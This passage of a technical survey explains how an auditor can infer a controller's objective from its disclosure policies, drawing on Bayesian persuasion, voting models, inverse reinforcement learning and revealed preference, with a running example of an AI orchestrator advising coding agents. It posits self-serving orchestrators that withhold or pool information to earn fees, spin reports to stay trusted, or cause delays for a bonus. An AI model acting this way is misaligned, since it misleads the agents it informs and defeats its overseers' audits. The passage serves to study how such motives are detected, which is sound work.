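where $\bar a$ is the share of citizens who support it and $u$ is a citizen's own payoff. Kolotilin and colleagues let $B$ cover both the government's private benefit from support and any effects that citizens' actions have on one another. The mathematics is the same under either reading, but the moral judgement is not.

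Suppose $B(\bar a)=\bar a$ and $\rho=1$. If each supporter creates a side effect worth 1 to other citizens, this formula is total welfare and the government is fully benevolent. If the 1 is instead what the government gains from staying in office, the same formula describes a government that gives its own interest as much weight as the citizens'. With the density $1.5-r$, both governments ban all outlets with standards above 0.25. Changing the prior or the citizens' alternatives won't distinguish them, because their objectives are the same function. The auditor can learn from the cutoff how the government trades support against the citizens' own payoffs, but not why it values support. To find that out, the auditor would need separate evidence on the size of the side effect or of the private benefit.

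With the side effect from the joining example, governments with mathematically different objectives can choose the same policy. If each supporter is worth 1.5 to others, a fully benevolent government gets $1.5+(\omega-r)$ from each one. Dividing by 1.5 gives $1+\frac{2}{3}(\omega-r)$, which represents the same preferences with $\rho=2/3$. Because this is below 6/7, the government bans every outlet, as does one that cares only about support.

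Both results depend on the distribution of citizens' views. In a polarised society, views cluster around two peaks, so their density is not log-concave. *On Monotone Persuasion* finds that in this case, a government that wants only support either bans all outlets or permits a single moderate one. An auditor who expected every government to permit the friendliest outlets first would misread this policy.

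### Selfish and utilitarian controllers in elections

A single voter can decide an election for everybody, so even a controller that wants to maximise voters' welfare may disagree with the voter it has to persuade. *Publicly Persuading Voters* (Sun, Schram and Sloof, 2024) examines what such a controller and a selfish one would tell the public. Voters choose between the status quo and a reform whose unknown quality $k$ lies between −1 and 1. If the reform passes, voter $i$ gets $k-\tau_i$, where $\tau_i$ is her private threshold for supporting it. The reform passes if its share of the vote exceeds $q$. The controller decides in advance what to publish about $k$, without knowing the individual thresholds.

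A selfish controller wants the reform whenever $k$ exceeds a fixed cutoff of its own, which may be so low that it always wants the reform. A utilitarian controller wants it whenever $k$ exceeds the average threshold. In large elections, both do best with a policy that reveals $k$ exactly inside an interval $[a,b]$ and otherwise announces only whether $k$ is below $a$ or above $b$. Sun and colleagues call this a censorship policy in the earlier version of the paper. Either $a$ or $b$ may lie at the limit of $k$'s range, in which case the controller pools states only at the other end. The result for the utilitarian controller requires a mild condition on how voters' thresholds are distributed.

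The two controllers can thus have policies of the same form. They would have identical policies in very large elections if the limits of $a$ and $b$ depended on the controller only through the quality above which it wants the reform. Sun and colleagues prove that this is not so in general. The limits depend on two features of the controller:

- $\varphi^*$, the quality above which it wants the reform to pass
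- $z^*$, the quality at which it would agree with the deciding voter if her threshold were exactly that high

For a selfish controller, $z^*$ and $\varphi^*$ are equal because it does not care about anyone's threshold. A utilitarian controller, however, learns about the other voters from the deciding voter's threshold. If that voter is hard to convince, the others probably are too, and the reform is worth less to them. Its $z^*$ therefore differs from its $\varphi^*$, unless $\varphi^*$ equals the threshold of the deciding voter in a very large election.

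Suppose voters' thresholds are uniform between −2 and 2, $k$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the reform requires 70% of the vote. These numbers satisfy the conditions of the theorem. In a very large election, the deciding voter's threshold is 0.8. The average threshold is 0, so a utilitarian controller would like the reform to pass whenever $k$ is positive, but it can't achieve this. If it pools all the states above some cutoff, the deciding voter will vote yes only if those states average at least 0.8, and the lowest cutoff that achieves this is $b=0.6$.

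To find $a$, suppose that the deciding voter's threshold is $x$. Then 70% of voters have thresholds between −2 and $x$, and 30% have thresholds between $x$ and 2. The average over all voters is

$$0.7\cdot\frac{x-2}{2}+0.3\cdot\frac{x+2}{2}=0.5x-0.4 ,$$

which equals $x$ at −0.8. The utilitarian controller therefore reveals everything between −0.8 and 0.6 and pools the states at either end.

A partisan controller wants the reform to pass whatever its quality. It also pools the states above 0.6, because it faces the same voter and cannot persuade her with a lower cutoff. But it reveals every state below 0.6, including the worst ones. The two policies differ only when $k$ is below −0.8, which happens one time in ten, and in those cases the partisan reveals more.

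Despite this difference, the reform passes under both policies exactly when $k$ exceeds 0.6. The average voter gains 0.16 from either policy, compared with 0.09 under full disclosure and 0.25 if the utilitarian controller could dictate the result. An auditor could tell the controllers apart by reading their rules but not from the election results alone, because the rules differ only in states where the reform fails anyway. In a very large election, a partisan could pool those states too, with almost no loss to itself.

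A selfish controller that, like the utilitarian one, wants the reform only when $k$ is positive has $z^*=\varphi^*=0$. It would choose yet another interval, revealing only the states between 0 and 0.6, and the reform would again pass exactly when $k$ exceeds 0.6. These two controllers agree on when the reform should pass and produce the same results, but they reveal different states, so one threshold is not enough for exact equivalence.

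Whether the partisan and utilitarian controllers choose the same policy depends on how hard the deciding voter is to persuade. With a 60% rule, her threshold is only 0.4, and either controller could get the reform passed whenever $k$ exceeds −0.2. The partisan does so, but the utilitarian controller gets it passed only when $k$ exceeds 0, because below that the reform would hurt the average voter. In the joining example, too, the controllers agree because both want more than the receivers will allow, and each pushes them to the same limit.

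The two controllers still publish different information when the group is small. Sun and colleagues describe a university that informs a committee about its own research proposals and wants them funded whatever their quality. If the thresholds are suitably distributed, the university pools only the best proposals, however many members the committee has. An adviser who wanted the best decisions for the committee as a whole would generally pool a different interval of proposals.

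### Partly benevolent policymakers who act like selfish ones

In these models, a single controller picks its favourite policy from those that receivers will go along with. When several people control policy, even a preference for the public good may not affect what they do. *How much benevolence is benevolent enough?* (Leeson 2006) argues this for two politicians who each choose between making good policy and catering to special interests. The model is about policy in general, not disclosure, but it applies to any two officials who jointly control what the public learns.

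If both politicians make good policy, each gets $a$. If only one caters to special interests, he gets $b$ and the other gets nothing. If both cater, each gets $b/2$. Leeson assumes that $b>a>b/2>0$ and that the public does best when neither caters and worst when both do. Selfish politicians then face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by catering, so both cater.

Leeson's partly benevolent politician most wants both politicians to make good policy, even though he would gain more personally by catering alone. But if the other caters, he would rather cater too. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both make good policy and one in which both cater. Which one they reach depends on how likely each thinks the other is to make good policy. Suppose a partly benevolent politician assigns a utility of 4 to joint good policy, 3 to catering alone, 1.5 to joint catering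 and 0 to making good policy alone. He makes good policy only if he thinks the other will do so with probability at least 0.6.

Leeson's own formula for this threshold is $\frac{b/2}{a-b/2}$. It gives 0.6 for these utilities but makes sense only if $a$ and $b$ stand for utilities in the benevolent politician's ranking. If they stand for the private payoffs, with $b$ larger than $a$, the fraction exceeds 1 and no amount of trust would be enough. This slip doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the ranking of the outcomes.

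Leeson expects trust to be scarce. Most voters have little reason to follow policy closely, so the politicians can't rely on them to punish whoever breaks an agreement. Political challengers have more reason to look for catering, but they may not recognise it. Even insiders often can't tell whether a colleague's policy serves the public or a special interest, because politicians present everything they do as public-spirited. Observational equivalence therefore helps cause the bad outcome. Neither politician can verify the other's motive, so each protects himself by acting as a selfish politician would, which gives the other even less reason to trust him.

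Leeson also considers an agreement to take turns at catering. A politician who keeps to it earns $b$ in half of the rounds and nothing in the others. If he breaks it, both cater from then on, and he earns $b/2$ in every round. The totals are the same, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter him. Letting one politician move first doesn't help either, because neither wants to take that risk.

Leeson's model supports a narrower claim than his conclusion that benevolence is "an all-or-nothing proposition". A fully benevolent politician makes good policy whatever the other does, but good policy is also an equilibrium for partly benevolent politicians, who will reach it if they trust each other enough. A controller that acts alone, like the orchestrator in the joining example, has no colleague to distrust, so it can't use distrust to excuse a harmful policy.

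In the model, good policy also reveals more about politicians' motives than catering does. If both politicians make good policy in a single round, neither can be selfish in Leeson's sense, because a selfish politician would have catered. If both cater, they may be selfish or partly benevolent but distrustful. An auditor who sees catering could still learn something by giving the politicians a reason to trust each other, because partly benevolent politicians might then switch to good policy, while selfish ones would continue to cater.

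## Why one environment is not enough, and when two are

An auditor who changes a controller's circumstances and watches how its policy responds can often tell apart objectives that look the same in one environment. But no such change reveals the scale of the objective, or any part of it that depends only on the state.

Suppose one controller's payoff is $v(a,\omega)$ and another's is $\alpha v(a,\omega)+c(\omega)$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $c$ is any function of the state. If message $s$ leads to action $a_s$, the other controller expects

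$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_\omega \mu_s(\omega)\bigl[\alpha v(a_s,\omega)+c(\omega)\bigr]=\alpha\sum_s P(s)\sum_\omega \mu_s(\omega)\,v(a_s,\omega)+\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\,c(\omega).$$

The last term is the same for every policy, because posteriors average to the prior. Both controllers therefore rank all policies in the same order, whatever the prior is and whatever the receivers want.

In the running case, the orchestrator might earn a bonus whenever the component is late, regardless of what the coding agents do. The bonus doesn't affect the orchestrator's disclosure rule, so the auditor cannot detect the bonus by reading rules. The bonus would matter if the orchestrator later controlled the schedule, because it could then earn the bonus by causing delays.

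In the joining example, $v_G$ and $v_B$ measure joining relative to staying out, so terms that depend only on the state cancel. The scale of the pair $(v_G,v_B)$ doesn't affect the optimal policy either, so only its direction is left to find. Of the 360 degrees of possible directions, partial pooling is optimal for 135, full disclosure for 90 and silence for 135. An auditor who sees partial pooling can rule out five-eighths of the directions, but total welfare and the fee both remain possible objectives.

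### The same gaps in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning usually deals with agents that act repeatedly. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. The agent maximises its expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1.

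Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which rewards fit a policy in one environment. Amin and Singh restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A reward vector $R$ makes the policy $\pi$ optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the matrix under the policy. The condition means the agent never gains by taking $a$ once and then returning to its policy. The all-zero reward always satisfies it, just as a constant objective fits any disclosure rule.

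Ng, Harada and Russell had found a less obvious gap in 1999. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, and pay the agent an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$. Nearly all of these payments cancel over time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so the payments do not change its best policy in any environment. This is called potential shaping, and it corresponds to adding $c(\omega)$ in the persuasion model.

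Potential shaping becomes a problem when an analyst estimates a reward for each state and action in one environment and then uses it in another. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the estimate may include a shaping term averaged over the first environment's transition probabilities. The estimate fits the old behaviour perfectly, but once those probabilities change, the shaping terms no longer cancel and the analyst may predict the wrong behaviour.

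Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a given policy. They study an entropy-regularised agent, which also values variety in its own choices, with weight $\lambda$. Such an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total it expects after that action. It therefore makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For any choice of a number $v(s)$ for each state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal and gives the agent an expected total of $v(s)$ from state $s$:

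$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The $n$ missing numbers are the values $v(s)$. If $\gamma=0$, the only unknown term is $v(s)$, which depends only on the state. If $\gamma>0$, the unknown values of later states also enter, weighted by the transition probabilities, so an observer cannot separate what an action earns now from what the agent expects it to earn later.

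*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that more data from the same environment will not close this gap. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards for events with zero probability under the agent's policy also remain unknown.

### Candour or reputation

Suppose a controller issues a report every day and either is candid or spins the news. Receivers trust it tomorrow if it is candid today, and distrust it otherwise. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and suppose the controller is candid 73% of the time, whether or not receivers currently trust it. The logarithm of the odds is then 1, and the formula gives

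$$r(\text{candid})-r(\text{spin})=1-0.5\,\bigl[v(\text{trusted})-v(\text{distrusted})\bigr].$$

If being trusted and being distrusted are worth the same to the controller, it gains 1 from candour itself. If being trusted is worth 6 more, the controller loses 2 whenever it is candid, and is candid only because being trusted benefits it later. Both explanations fit its behaviour perfectly, however many days the auditor watches.

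Now suppose the controller faces new receivers every day, who know nothing about its record, so its candour today no longer affects how much it is trusted tomorrow. A controller that values candour is still candid 73% of the time, but one that only wanted to be trusted is candid 12% of the time.

Econometricians often avoid needing another environment by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this an anchor action and warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". An auditor who assumed that spinning the news always earns zero would conclude that the controller likes candour, even if the controller only wants to be trusted. The resulting model would fit the controller's behaviour with the first set of receivers perfectly but fail to predict its behaviour with the new ones.

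### The two-environment theorem

Cao and colleagues show when a change of environment is enough. Suppose the same reward produces policy $\pi_1$ in one environment and $\pi_2$ in another. The formula has to give the same reward in both, so for every state and action

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}=v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s')-v_1(s)+\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s').$$

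These are $nk$ linear equations in only $2n$ unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing if

$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\,w_1(s')=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\,w_2(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only when $w_1$ or $w_2$ is constant. In that case, either the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, or no single reward fits both.

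*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces this definition with an equivalent test that is easier to run. Let $T^i_a$ be the transition matrix for action $a$ in environment $i$. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1 .$$

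The rank falls one short of the $2n$ unknowns because nobody can recover the constant. The candour example has two states and the rank is 3, so the change of receivers is enough.

Many ordinary changes pass the test. The same researchers generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all passed. A 100-square grid world, in which an agent moves from square to square, also passed when the two versions differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray. Comparing agents that differ only in their discount factors can also be enough. But if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward.

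Which environment the observer starts with also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. A reward learned in one works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail when the layout changes.

No number of environments is enough if part of the state changes independently of the agent. For example, a reward term that depends only on the weather adds the same amount to every policy's expected total reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the reward then remains unidentified however many agents one observes. The state $\omega$ in the persuasion model is such a variable, because the controller can report on it but not influence it.

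An observer may still be able to predict behaviour without identifying the reward. One test used a model of a firm that chooses its investment while factors outside its control change its productivity. Two versions of the model, with different amounts of variation in productivity, did not identify the reward, because they gave a rank of 552 and identification requires 799. But every reward that fitted both versions correctly predicted behaviour in a third, where productivity varied much more. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment also made it possible to recover the weights exactly.

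### Agents that never make mistakes

Cao and colleagues' theorem relies on the agent's mistakes, which show how much better one action is than another. Suppose the fee in the joining example is 0.5 and the orchestrator chooses among the three policies compared earlier (pooling, full disclosure and silence) with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\text{payoff}/0.15)$. The benevolent orchestrator then pools 73% of the time, discloses 27% of the time and is silent only 0.2% of the time. The self-serving one pools 67%, discloses 24% and is silent 9% of the time. Silence is a much bigger mistake for the benevolent orchestrator, so an auditor who counts silences can distinguish the two without changing anything.

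This works only if the auditor knows how mistakes depend on payoffs. A controller that rarely errs may have strong preferences or may be careful. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates rewards and degrees of rationality together, but has to fix the scale of the reward first.

An agent that always picks the best option provides less evidence per environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how an observer can make up for this by choosing many tasks. The person being observed has an unknown reward $\theta(s)$ that stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward $R(s)$. In every state, the person can either stay there for good or leave for a reference state worth zero. Staying shows that $\theta(s)+R(s)\ge 0$, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. By adjusting $R(s)$ between tasks, the observer can use each task to halve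 the range of possible values of $\theta(s)$ in all states at once. If each $\theta(s)$ lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01.

The known reward also provides a unit of measurement. Amin and Singh's earlier method changes only the environment, so it does not determine the scale of the reward. Their paper simulates a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best single-maze method still had an error of more than 5 on at least one square.

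There is no such guarantee when the observer can't choose the tasks, but Amin and colleagues bound the total number of serious mistakes the observer can make, even if an opponent picks the tasks. They also show that in a fixed environment, known rewards can never reveal a component of the objective on which all policies score the same. The term $c(\omega)$ in the persuasion model is such a component.

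### Agents that respond to one another

An agent's environment includes the other agents, so its actions with one set of partners may not show how it would act with another. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with two hunters who can hunt a stag together or each catch a hare. If both hunt the stag, an observer learns only that neither would do better by switching alone. The rewards when a partner chases hares could be anything. In the original game, each hunter would chase hares if the other did, but the observer can't rule out that stag hunting is best whatever the partner does. Similarly, when everybody in a team follows "carry on", nobody has seen what an agent would do if its colleagues stopped.

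Freihaut and Ramponi address this by assuming entropy-regularised players, who try every action some of the time. Even then, a single equilibrium may not be enough to determine the rewards. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives rank conditions for recovering rewards from such play, and keeps the whole set of possible rewards when the conditions fail.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026), the observer is a leader who commits to a policy, and a follower with an unknown reward responds. Suppose a ranger patrols the east of a park half the time. A poacher who goes east gains 4 if the ranger is absent and loses 2 if the ranger is present. If he goes west, he neither gains nor loses. He expects to gain 1 by going east, and so does a second poacher who would gain 10 or lose 8 there, so both go east. If the ranger instead patrols the east 60%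 of the time, the first poacher expects 0.4 and still goes east, while the second expects −0.8 and goes west.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who has watched only one pair of policies cannot be confident of choosing a good policy, even with unlimited data. Their method chooses leader policies that reveal more about the follower. The leader's loss from acting on the estimated reward then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ interactions, and no method can improve on that rate in the hardest cases. In a simulated anti-poaching task, their method matched or beat the alternatives, including some with access to an equilibrium of the game. An auditor who sets a controller's payments in advance is in the leader's position and can choose payments that reveal more about the controller.

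### Changing the joining example one feature at a time

The joining example shows which changes would be worth making. Let $\mu$ be the prior probability of the good state and let a joiner lose $L$ in the bad state. Agents follow the recommendation if $\mu\,p_G\ge(1-\mu)L\,p_B$. When the prior is too low for agents to join without a recommendation, a controller that pools recommends every good job and a share

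$$p_B=\frac{\mu}{(1-\mu)L}$$

of the bad ones. Comparing this policy with full disclosure and silence shows that pooling is optimal if

$$v_B\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_G+\frac{v_B}{L}\ge 0 .$$

Full disclosure is optimal if $v_G\ge 0\ge v_B$, and silence is optimal if neither $v_G$ nor $v_G+v_B/L$ is positive. The table gives each controller's policy after a single change to the original example and, where the controller pools, the share of bad jobs it recommends. It includes a controller that cares only about the external benefit, because an auditor could easily mistake it for one of the others.

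| Change | Benevolent | Self-serving | Serves outsiders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pools, 3/7 | Pools, 3/7 | Pools, 3/7 |
| Prior rises to 0.4 | Pools, 2/3 | Pools, 2/3 | Pools, 2/3 |
| External benefit falls to 0.5 | Discloses fully | Pools, 3/7 | Pools, 3/7 |
| Fee becomes negative | Pools, 3/7 | Stays silent | Pools, 3/7 |
| Bad-state loss rises to 2 | Discloses fully | Pools, 3/14 | Pools, 3/14 |

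Raising the prior changes every controller's policy but does not help distinguish their motives. The prior affects how many bad jobs agents will tolerate, but it does not appear in the conditions for pooling. No other prior would help either. Once the prior reaches 0.5, agents join without being told anything, so all three controllers can stay silent.

Reducing the external benefit to 0.5 separates the benevolent controller from the self-serving one because a joiner in the bad state now causes society a net loss of 0.5. The benevolent controller therefore switches to full disclosure, which gives welfare of 0.45, compared with 0.30 under pooling. The self-serving controller still collects its fee and has no reason to change. But continued pooling doesn't prove that a controller is self-serving, since one devoted to outsiders would also continue. To distinguish these two, the auditor has to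 make the fee negative, for instance by charging the orchestrator for each joiner. A fee of exactly zero would not be enough, because the self-serving controller would then be indifferent and might choose any policy.

Raising the loss to 2 also makes joining in the bad state harmful overall, so the benevolent controller discloses. The self-serving controller reduces the share of bad jobs it recommends from 3/7 to 3/14, but only because the joiners are more cautious. An auditor might mistake this for concern about them. A smaller increase, to 1.2, would not separate the two controllers, because joining in the bad state would still be worth 0.3 to society and both would pool with probability 5/14.

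### Finding the welfare weight

Most controllers have mixed motives. Suppose a controller puts weight $w$ on welfare and $1-w$ on its fees, with $w$ greater than 0 and less than 1. With the original payoffs for joiners, one more joiner in the bad state is worth

$$v_B=w(e-1)+(1-w)f$$

to it. As the auditor gradually lowers the external benefit $e$, the controller goes on pooling until $v_B$ reaches zero. It switches to full disclosure at

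$$e^*=1-\frac{f(1-w)}{w}.$$

For $w=0.8$ and $f=1$, the switching point is 0.75. An auditor who knows the fee can work backwards from the switching point to the welfare weight:

$$w=\frac{f}{f+1-e^*}.$$

If the auditor doesn't know the fee, the switching point does not determine $w$. A switch at 0.75 also fits a controller with $w=0.5$ and a fee of 0.25, or one with $w=0.2$ and a fee of 0.0625. Dividing the objective by $w$ doesn't change the controller's choices, and it turns the objective into welfare plus $f(1-w)/w$ for each joiner. The switching point therefore determines only $f(1-w)/w$, not $f$ and $w$ separately.

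The auditor can solve this problem with a known payment, which plays the same role as the task rewards of Amin and colleagues. Suppose the auditor restores the external benefit to 1.5 and charges the controller $t$ for each joiner. The controller now switches to full disclosure at

$$t^*=f+\frac{0.5\,w}{1-w}.$$

For the controller with $w=0.8$ and $f=1$, this happens at a charge of 3. The earlier switch at $e^*=0.75$ implies that $f=0.25\,w/(1-w)$. Substituting this gives $0.75\,w/(1-w)=3$, so $w=0.8$ and $f=1$. The two switching points together determine $w$ and $f$, provided the controller cares about the charge exactly as much as about the fee.

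An auditor may not be able to lower the external benefit far enough to see a switch. If the fee is 1, every controller with a welfare weight below 0.5 still pools even when the external benefit is zero. To learn which of them cares more about welfare, the auditor would have to offer jobs in which each joiner harms others.

### The objective must stay the same

All of these inferences assume that changing the environment does not change the objective. Cao and colleagues assume that both policies come from the same reward, and Amin and colleagues assume that the person's own reward stays the same in every task. In the joining example, $v_G$ and $v_B$ do change with the external benefit, but the weights the controller gives to the joiners' payoffs, the benefit for others and its fee must stay fixed.

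The auditor can combine evidence from different environments only by assuming that the orchestrator's goals stay the same. Otherwise, an orchestrator that pools when the external benefit is 1.5 and discloses when it is 0.5 may have been benevolent throughout, or self-serving at first and benevolent later. An AI orchestrator's goals could change between the two tests if the developer replaced the model, or if the auditor changed its instructions to describe the new benefit and the new wording also affected its goals.

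The auditor also has to check that nothing else in the environment has changed. If the company that pays the fee stops paying when the external benefit falls, a self-serving orchestrator becomes indifferent and may disclose everything. It would then look benevolent, although its objective has not changed.

Testing in more environments partly checks whether the orchestrator's objective has stayed the same. For fixed weights, $v_B$ is linear in the external benefit, so it can cross zero only once. Suppose an orchestrator pools when the external benefit is 1.5, discloses at 0.5 and pools again at 0.3. Unless it is indifferent about joiners in the bad state, no fixed weights fit all three choices, and the auditor knows that the objective has changed or the model is wrong. An orchestrator that switches only once passes this check, but its objective may still have changed between the tests.

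## What choice data reveal about the controller's preferences

An auditor who cannot change the controller's circumstances may still have a record of its choices, and can use revealed-preference theory to work out which objectives could have produced them. The theory was first developed to study consumers' purchases. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to check whether a finite list of purchases could come from someone with stable preferences, without assuming any formula for those preferences.

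Suppose apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and a shopper spends 5 on two apples and a loaf. The next week the prices reverse, and she spends 5 on one apple and two loaves. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost 4. If she had swapped the baskets, she would have eaten the same food over the two weeks and had 1 left over each time. Whatever her tastes, she was not buying the best she could afford. Afriat proved that if no chain of swaps leaves the shopper with money to spare, then some objective fits all her purchases.

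The argument assumes that the shopper always wants a little more of something. A shopper who didn't care what she ate might have bought any basket, just as a controller with a constant objective might have picked any rule.

Economists apply Afriat's idea to persuasion by varying the menu, the set of actions open to the receivers. Their results differ in how many menus the auditor must observe and whether the observed choices are the controller's or the receivers'.

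### Asking the controller to rank rules

The richest data are a controller's rankings of every possible disclosure rule, not just its favourite, for every menu. Jakobsen (2021), in *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion*, proves that these rankings alone identify the payoffs and prior beliefs of both the controller and the receiver. They reveal the receiver's payoffs because the controller's valuation of a rule changes where the receiver switches actions. In the joining example, a self-serving orchestrator values the pooling rule at $0.6f$, but a rule that recommends slightly more bad jobs is worth nothing to it because agents stop following the recommendation.

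Even a small part of the ranking can distinguish controllers that have the same favourite rule. Suppose the auditor changes only the list of permitted rules, forbidding the pooling rule but allowing the orchestrator either to disclose everything or to use a diluted rule, which applies the pooling rule to 70% of jobs and discloses nothing about the rest. Full disclosure gives welfare of 0.75 and the diluted rule gives 0.63, so a benevolent orchestrator discloses everything. Fees are $0.3f$ under full disclosure and $0.42f$ under the diluted rule, so a self-serving orchestrator chooses the diluted rule.

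More generally, a controller is indifferent between these options when the diluted rule covers a share

$$q=\frac{v_G}{v_G+v_B}$$

of jobs. This is 5/6 for the benevolent orchestrator and 1/2 for the self-serving one. If the fee is 1 and the orchestrator puts weight $w$ on welfare, the share is $(1+1.5w)/(2+w)$, so an auditor who finds the point of indifference can solve for $w$. However, a controller that serves only outsiders also switches at 1/2. The auditor would still have to change the fee to distinguish it from the self-serving one.

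A ranking for a single menu also doesn't reveal what the controller expects to happen after it speaks. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, study a sender who worries that receivers will learn more than she tells them. Suppose a self-serving orchestrator expects a fact-checker to reveal the state half the time, whichever rule it chooses. Each rule's value moves halfway towards the value of full disclosure, so the order of the rules doesn't change. The auditor can detect this expectation by offering the orchestrator a guaranteed payment to give up the job. Expecting the fact-checker lowers the value of pooling from $0.6f$ to $0.45f$, so this orchestrator would accept $0.5f$, while one that expected no fact-checker would refuse.

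### Silence because information is expensive

A controller may also say little because finding out more is costly. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, 2025) shows how to estimate this cost from the controller's preferences over menus, the sets of actions the receiver could have.

Suppose a benevolent orchestrator needs a test to tell whether a job is good. If the test were free, full disclosure would make the job worth 0.75 per agent. If the orchestrator considers the job no better than a guaranteed 0.55, the test must cost at least the difference, 0.20, because otherwise the orchestrator would do better by buying the test. The auditor repeats this comparison across menus, and the largest difference is the lowest cost that fits all the choices.

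The ranking can also show whether the controller pays for information or has a limited set of free sources. Suppose a lottery decides whether the receiver's choice counts or a fixed action replaces it. A controller with free sources ranks the menus as before. A controller that pays for information may change its ranking, because the information is now less likely to affect the outcome but costs the same.

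Higashi and colleagues also give a simple test for a conflict of interest. It uses two actions, $a$ and $b$, whose outcomes don't depend on the state, where the controller prefers the outcome of $a$. If the receiver does too, adding $b$ to a menu that contains only $a$ makes no difference to the controller. If the controller would rather leave $b$ out, it must expect the receiver to choose $b$. If the model's other conditions hold, this test distinguishes controllers who share the receiver's preferences from those who don't.

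A benevolent controller can fail this test. If joining a job is certain to lower an agent's payoff by 0.5 and raise others' combined payoff by 1.5, total welfare rises by 1 when the agent joins, but the agent would rather stay out. A benevolent controller would therefore like to remove the option of staying out, as would one that collects a fee.

### Inferring the objective from receivers' choices

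An auditor may have no access to the controller. Jakobsen's *Revealed Persuasion* (2024) uses only receivers' choices. In its model, the controller and the receiver care about the same outcomes but may rank them differently. Each action leads to an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, in each state. The receiver's utility over outcomes is $u$, and the controller's is $v$.

A guessing game shows how the receiver's choices reveal $v$. Suppose the receiver has to guess whether a component is sound. The outcome is $x$ if she is right and $y$ if she is wrong, and she prefers $x$. A controller that also prefers $x$ tells her the state, so she is always right. A controller that prefers $y$ wants her to be wrong, and the best it can do is say nothing. The auditor can vary $y$ and find the point where her accuracy drops, which is where the controller is indifferent between $x$ and $y$.

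Suppose a right guess earns the agent 1, while a wrong guess earns her nothing and pays the orchestrator $z$. If it puts weight $w$ on her payoff and $1-w$ on its own, it stops informing her when

$$z>\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

For $w=0.8$, this happens at a payment of 4. If 70% of components are sound, her accuracy then falls from 100% to 70%, because without information she always guesses "sound". So the auditor can estimate the welfare weight without seeing a message.

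Jakobsen proves that several kinds of data are enough, provided that they cover every finite menu and really do come from persuasion:

- The receiver's ranking of menus, or how often she takes each action, determines both utility functions and the prior. The utility functions are unique up to scale and an added constant.
- How often she takes each action in each state, or even a bare list of the actions she ever takes, determines both utility functions. It also determines the prior, unless the two sides have the same preferences.

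The exception arises because a controller with the receiver's preferences tells her everything. She then picks the best action in each state, and her prior no longer affects what she does.

The receiver's ranking of menus is imperfect evidence because it reflects her beliefs about the controller, which may be wrong. An agent who wrongly trusts the orchestrator may value the guessing game at 1, even though the orchestrator will stay silent and she will earn only 0.7. Jakobsen calls such receivers optimistic, and shows that their ranking identifies a controller whose interests are closer to theirs than the real controller's are. An auditor can detect the error by comparing the value receivers put on each menu with what they earn from it.

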